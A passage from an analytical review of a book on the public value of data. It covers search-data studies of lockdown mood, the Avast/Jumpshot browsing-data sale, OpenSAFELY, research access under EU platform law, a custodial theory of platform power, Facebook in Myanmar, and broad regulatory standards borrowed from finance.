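| Sadness | +4.6 | +4.1 |
| Divorce | −11.3 | −6.5 |
| Stress | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Suicide | −12.8 | −6.1 |

The rise in searches about boredom was very large, at about two standard deviations in Europe. The results for sadness in Europe and for loneliness and worry in the United States are only weakly statistically significant. Brodeur and colleagues concluded that lockdown may have severely affected people's mental health, which is hard to reconcile with the falls in searches about stress and suicide.

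Their comparison with 2019, when there was no pandemic, also mixes the effect of lockdown with the effect of the virus, a problem that Foa and colleagues wanted to avoid. The only adjustment for the virus is for the previous day's deaths. Foa and colleagues tested their searches against a survey, but Brodeur and colleagues assumed that searches represent feelings. If the British result holds elsewhere, their loneliness figures may be a poor measure of how lonely people were.

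The two teams' findings are closer than their conclusions. Both found more boredom and less stress, and Brodeur and colleagues saw the increase in loneliness searches fade within weeks. The evidence supports the claim that mood in Britain and several similar countries recovered during lockdown, contrary to many predictions, but it does not establish that lockdown caused the recovery. It is also unclear how far the research demonstrates the value of search data, because the YouGov survey provided the most important evidence and showed which searches to ignore.

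### Do the benefits need openness?

Gilbert wants more data in the public domain, but few of his examples require publishing anyone's personal records. Citymapper uses data about buses and trains, the economists publish statistics about places, the lockdown studies used totals, and the NHS used its own records to invite patients. A supporter of the privacy-first view could accept most of this, though Véliz would still object to the stores of personal data that Google and the tax authorities use to produce their totals.

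Trade in records about individuals raises different concerns. Avast, a maker of antivirus software, promised to protect its users from tracking. In February 2024 the US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC, alleged that Avast had instead collected their browsing histories, stored them indefinitely and sold them through a subsidiary, Jumpshot, to more than 100 other companies. The FTC also alleged that Avast did this without adequate notice or consent, and that buyers could link the data back to individuals. The Record reported that a contract with the advertising group Omnicom, worth about $2 million a year, allowed Omnicom to match the data to data brokers' records person by person. The FTC's final order required Avast to pay $16.5 million and delete the data, and banned it from selling browsing data for advertising.

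Removing names doesn't make a browsing history anonymous. A web address can contain a user name or an email address, and a few visits to the sites of a workplace, a local school and a clinic may be enough to identify someone. Jumpshot's staff may have been honourable, but they could not protect anyone once more than 100 buyers had the data. SparkToro, a marketing research company, published a defence of Jumpshot that praised the staff as honourable and called the worries about privacy misplaced.

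Jumpshot may have a closer connection with the book. Eden says that Gilbert complains about privacy advocates shutting down his source of customer intelligence, but doesn't name the source. Jumpshot closed in January 2020 after press reports about its data. Hitwise, which measured people's online behaviour, had relied on Jumpshot and paused its updates, according to Search Engine Land's *Hitwise halts some reporting services in wake of Jumpshot’s closing*. AdExchanger's *Hitwise Shuts Down Less Than A Month After Jumpshot Closes Shop* reported that Hitwise ended its US operations within weeks. Gilbert's former employer Experian had once owned Hitwise, and the advance praise for *Good Data* on NetGalley includes a quotation from Avast's chief commercial officer. Either Jumpshot or Hitwise would fit Eden's description, but the link remains a guess because Gilbert does not appear to have named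 the source outside the book.

Eden also says the book compares giving data to technology companies with donating organs, which he finds distasteful. The comparison is partly right, since both can help strangers, and people who give data lose less because they keep it. But unlike organ donors, Avast's users did not know what they were giving or why. Most countries also forbid the sale of organs because they want donation to remain a gift, so the analogy supports Véliz's ban on trading personal data at least as well as it supports Gilbert. It fits a patient who lets researchers use a medical record better than it fits a Facebook user.

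### NHS records and the problem of trust

In 2020, a team led by the doctor and researcher Ben Goldacre at Oxford worked with partners to build OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse medical records without removing them from the secure data centres of the companies that supply GPs' software. A researcher writes a program and tests it on made-up data with the same structure. OpenSAFELY then runs the program on the real records. Before releasing the results, staff check them for small numbers that could identify a patient. The researcher sees only tables and charts, and anyone can look up which programs have run.

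Researchers lost very little scientific power by using this method. The first major study used the records of 17 million adults in England, of whom nearly 11,000 had died with Covid-19. It found that Black and South Asian people faced a higher risk of death than white people, even after the researchers adjusted for deprivation and existing illness. The platform later grew to cover almost all of England's GP records.

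In May 2021, weeks after *Good Data* came out, the NHS announced a more conventional plan to collect GP records from across England into a central database for planning and research. More than a million people opted out in one month, and the government postponed the plan indefinitely. Weak assurances about privacy reduced the data researchers could use, whereas Gilbert tends to weigh privacy against the benefits of data.

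Access has widened slowly since then. OpenSAFELY was limited to research on Covid-19 until 2025, when ministers authorised a pilot for other subjects. In April 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, promised up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service. It is meant to replace a complicated set of separate applications with a single secure route to NHS data, and its first services were due by the end of 2026.

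Secure analysis works well for research, because researchers look for patterns and don't need names. Some public services need to know who somebody is, and Coyle's examples come from these services. She told King that Britain's contact-tracing app would have been far more useful if it had sent people's contacts to a central government database. She thought worry about surveillance pushed the government towards Apple and Google's design, which kept the information on people's phones.

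The example is weaker than it looks. The government's centralised app had also failed technically, detecting only about 4% of nearby iPhones in a trial on the Isle of Wight, although this was partly because Apple restricts what apps can do in the background. Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the decentralised version had prevented between roughly 280,000 and 600,000 infections in its first three months. A central database might have helped epidemiologists learn more about how the virus spread, but the decentralised design still provided much of the benefit while protecting privacy.

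Coyle's other example is harder to solve with engineering. If officials combined health, school, police and social services data, they could find and help children at risk earlier, but the system would have to name each child so that a social worker could visit. Coyle asks who would then know that a child came from a "troubled family", and whether the label would follow the child into adult life. Questions like these are behind her reservation about the book, which is that the rules for using data did not yet exist.

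## Gilbert's proposals for data and technology companies

Gilbert agrees that the use of data needs rules, but in *Should Governments Be Data-Optimists?* he wrote that competition law and data protection law will not tame digital power by themselves. Competition law deals with companies that shut out rivals or exploit customers, and data protection law with how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people. Much of what people fear about social media falls under neither. If a court split Facebook into five rival networks, a false rumour could still spread on all five, and whoever started it would need no personal data about the people who read it.

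In May 2021 the Bennett Institute and StateUp, a firm Gilbert advises, held a panel discussion to mark the book's publication. In its announcement, *Rethinking how we regulate Big Tech* (2021), the Bennett Institute asked whether advertising and market power were really the most worrying things about Facebook and Google.

The two kinds of law can also work against each other. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They mostly kept the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, although it lasted among advertising suppliers. The study supports Gilbert's view that a privacy law can strengthen large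 companies, but doesn't show that the effect is permanent.

### Opening company data

Technology companies hold data that could help the public, but they mostly use it to make money. Eden reports that the book's discussion of ethics leads Gilbert to propose that the largest companies make their data openly available to help with big problems. His model is the pandemic, when Apple, Google and Microsoft released figures on people's movements and searches, which officials could use to see whether the public was following distancing rules.

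But the companies did this voluntarily and could stop at any time. Apple and Google both ended their mobility reports in 2022. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook. Its replacement is open only to approved researchers. Public agencies need a legal right to company data if they are to rely on it.

Eden objects that open data would also help advertisers. It would, since anyone can use public data, and Bought By Many itself used search data to find customers. Gilbert would probably not see this as a drawback, because he thinks better marketing helps small firms. The objection is stronger when the data is detailed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers, with names replaced by numbers. Within days, *New York Times* reporters had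 identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. A company can publish rough totals or give a few people supervised access to detailed records, but it can't safely make the detailed records public.

The EU has chosen supervised access through Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which gives researchers two routes to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator checks that the applicants are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. It then orders the company to provide access. The company can ask for changes if disclosure would endanger security or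 trade secrets.

These conditions largely answer Eden's objection, because an advertiser would not qualify. But they make the law much narrower than Gilbert's proposal. The research must help people understand or reduce "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections and public health. An economist who wanted Google's records to find out what newly unemployed people need would struggle to qualify. The EU opened the data so that outsiders could check on the companies, whereas Gilbert mainly wants to use it for other public purposes.

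Companies have been slow to cooperate even on public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a similar right of access, but does not itself give researchers access.

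Gilbert values search data more than any other kind. Governments have ordered Google to share it, but only with competitors. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on people's searches and clicks at a fair price. To protect privacy, Google initially offered only queries that at least 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. DuckDuckGo complained that this left out about 99% of queries. Rare queries matter to small search engines because they have too few users to learn enough from their own data. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must anonymise the data and whether AI chatbot providers may also receive it.

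In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with "qualified competitors". Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the sharing during the appeal.

Neither measure entitles a health agency or a sociologist to any data. Users may benefit if rivals build better search engines, but these rivals will have the same commercial reasons as Google to keep what they learn to themselves. Gilbert's claim that competition law is not enough is therefore convincing here, because competition law can move data from one company to another but is not designed to put it to public use.

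### Digital legitimacy

Chapter 8 sets out Gilbert's framework for digital legitimacy, which he offers to policymakers and elected representatives as a practical way to judge technology companies. He wants to avoid both the moralising of the companies' critics and the ideology of chief executives such as Mark Zuckerberg and Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir. Later in 2021, in a talk at Jesus College, Cambridge, he asked whether the big companies might distribute more power than they gather for themselves.

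Gilbert and the political philosopher Amanda Greene give the fuller theory in their 2024 paper, *Social Media and Mass Empowerment*. Greene lectured on an early version in November 2021, and Harvard's announcement of the lecture, *More Data, More Power?*, describes the reasoning she and Gilbert oppose. Facebook has immense power and an unprecedented amount of data, so people infer that the power comes from the data and that limits on collection would reduce it. Greene and Gilbert think this inference misses what is distinctive about Facebook's power.

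Greene and Gilbert first reject two established models of power. Sovereign power is the power of a ruler, who gives orders and can punish people who disobey. Meta has a little of this power, since it can delete posts and close accounts. Structural power works without orders, because the way a society is organised gives some people more options and others fewer. For example, the only employer in a town has structural power over job-seekers, even without threatening anyone. Greene and Gilbert argue that neither model accounts for how a company like Meta also gives power to its users, who can do things together that they could not do before.

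It does this through what Greene and Gilbert call minimalist permission structures. A social network lets people take a few simple actions, such as posting, sharing, inviting and forming a group, and largely leaves them to decide what the actions are for. Greene and Gilbert draw on the philosophers John Searle and H. L. A. Hart to explain how new powers grow out of these permissions. Searle held that institutions exist because people collectively recognise them. A banknote, for example, is money because everyone treats it as money. Hart pointed out that law enables people to do things, such as make a will or a contract, as well as forbidding things, and that it depends on people accepting shared rules about what counts as law.

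Suppose that after a flood somebody starts a Facebook group for a street. The software lets her admit and remove members, but her neighbours make her the head of a relief committee if they accept that she may decide who gets the sandbags. The hashtag began in a similar way. Twitter's users started marking topics with the # sign in 2007, and the company turned the marks into links two years later.

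If users can make so many things out of a few permissions, the company can't foresee or direct what they will make. Greene and Gilbert call such systems "versatile – and thus unsteerable". A ruler is responsible for his orders, but Meta did not order anyone to form a relief committee or a lynch mob. Greene and Gilbert therefore propose a "custodial" framework, which makes the company responsible for the patterns of empowerment that its system sustains. Meta would be responsible for who gains power through Facebook, and over whom, even when it didn't intend those outcomes.

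The word "unsteerable" goes too far. Facebook's software decides which posts people see first. In 2018 the company began to favour posts that drew comments and shares, with the stated aim of bringing friends and families closer. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, Facebook's own researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage, and European political parties told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages. Facebook could clearly influence what happened on its site, though it did not get the result it said it wanted. Its power to rank posts gives it more responsibility than the provider of a neutral tool.

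The framework also needs someone to judge whether the custodian has done its job. In earlier work, summarised on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Greene defended Max Weber's standard, under which a state is legitimate if its subjects regard it as having a valid claim to exercise power. This standard would be hard to apply to a social network, because the people it harms may not be its users. *Platform Legitimacy Between Rights and Rule* (2026), also listed on PhilPeople, separates three complaints about platforms: that they have the power to violate rights, that they cause harm without violating rights, and that they govern their users in the wrong way. A custodian could do well on one of these and badly on another, so a regulator would need to know which matters most.

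### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators reported the following year that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred. Eden says the book glosses over the killings and calls Facebook's part in them "an engineering problem waiting to be solved". Finlayson reads the book more kindly, saying that Gilbert does not deny the harm and also shows how a free, advertising-funded service helped ordinary people to protest.

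Part of the problem was technical. Many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a way of encoding Burmese letters that differs from the international standard, and Facebook's software often could not read it. But staffing was a decision for managers, and Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, although activists had already been warning it about hate speech. The *New York Times* also found that army personnel had spread propaganda through pages disguised as fan sites for pop stars and other celebrities, which did not depend on any fault in the software.

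The custodial framework handles the case better than the phrase Eden quotes. Facebook had not ordered the violence, so a theory about a ruler's commands hardly applies. A custodian would have to ask who was gaining power over whom. Here, an army could reach millions of people under false names, while the minority it was attacking had little means of reply. Facebook had received warnings of this but did too little, as it admitted in 2018.

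The framework is less useful for what happened next. When Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, its opponents used Facebook to organise strikes and civil disobedience. The army blocked the site within days, and Facebook banned the army later that month. The resistance was now gaining power from the same features the persecutors had used, and Facebook had to decide whose power to take away. Most people outside the army would agree with Facebook's decision. But engineers could not have made it by improving the software, and nobody in Myanmar had chosen Facebook to make it.

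The nearest legal equivalent of the custodial idea is another part of the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks that arise from their design and use. Platforms therefore have to deal with patterns as well as individual posts. The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements concerns this duty. But the law covers only risks in the EU, so it would not have protected the Rohingya.

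### Data ethics and broad standards

The last chapter of the book is about data ethics for large technology companies. According to the Bennett Institute, one of the book's questions is whether such companies can really be ethical. Eden dismisses the chapter's treatment as "a GCSE level run through Kant, the Trolley Problem, and Aristotle" (English pupils take GCSE exams at 16). All three are at least relevant starting points. Kant held that one must never treat people merely as a means, which is a reason not to collect their data secretly. The trolley problem asks whether one may sacrifice one person to save five, and a company faces a milder version when it risks some users' privacy for research that could help many others. Aristotle's ethics is about character, so it raises the question of what habits a company encourages in its staff.

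The three can lead to conflicting decisions about the same data set, and a company that chooses between them will be tempted to pick whichever suits its business. Data ethics can help conscientious employees with decisions that the law leaves open, but it cannot replace an outside regulator.

Gilbert's idea for regulation comes from finance, where he used to work. *5 Ways to Rethink Big Tech Regulation*, Muck's report on the May 2021 panel, records that he praised the "vague standards" of a British initiative called Treating Customers Fairly. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, told firms to achieve six broad outcomes, including clear information and products that perform as customers have been led to expect. It let firms decide how. Gilbert thought this had made the industry put customers first and had increased public trust. He offered it as an inspiration for technology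 companies rather than a blueprint. Broad standards are attractive because they still apply when a company invents something that no detailed rule mentions.

The other speakers made different proposals. Greene warned that heavily precautionary rules could harm both companies and users, and suggested "quasi self-regulation" for companies willing to experiment on a small scale. Coyle saw a case for building up the technical expertise of existing regulators. Muck cites as an example Ofcom, the communications regulator, which was taking on the regulation of social media. The barrister Jamie Susskind disagreed more deeply. He said responsibility now lay either with individuals or with the industry, and that society should instead collectively set and enforce rules and standards.

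Susskind's point shows a gap in Gilbert's proposal. A vague standard gives power to whoever interprets it, which is often the company, since it knows its own products best. A regulator can prevent this only if it can see what the company is doing and is ready to punish it.

British finance shows both the danger and the strength of broad standards. Banks sold millions of people payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. Many buyers could never have claimed, and some didn't know they had bought it. The mis-selling continued after the regulator set out its six outcomes in 2006, and firms eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation. Muck gives no evidence that public trust rose, and this scandal makes that rise hard to believe. Yet the broad standards also helped the victims. The banks challenged the regulator's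 approach to compensation in court, arguing that it could not use general principles to add to its detailed rules, but they lost in 2011.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which replaced the old regulator in 2013, later decided that fair treatment was too weak a standard. Its Consumer Duty came into force in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for those no longer sold. Firms must "act to deliver good outcomes" for retail customers. They have to avoid causing foreseeable harm, offer fair value, check that customers understand what they are buying, and monitor the results. Their boards must review the evidence at least once a year.

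The Duty is still a broad standard, which is the part of the model Gilbert liked, but the regulator now also requires proof, which the "vague standards" did not. Customers did not gain a new right to sue firms that break the Duty, so enforcement remains with the regulator, whereas Susskind would want it to lie with the wider public.

A social network would find the Duty harder to apply than a bank does. A bank can calculate whether a customer paid too much for a loan, but there is no agreed way to tell whether an hour of watching videos was a good outcome. The Duty also protects only a firm's customers, and most of the Rohingya's losses had nothing to do with how Facebook treated them as customers. A technology regulator would therefore need to combine a duty of this kind with a responsibility to outsiders, which Greene and Gilbert's custodial framework can provide.
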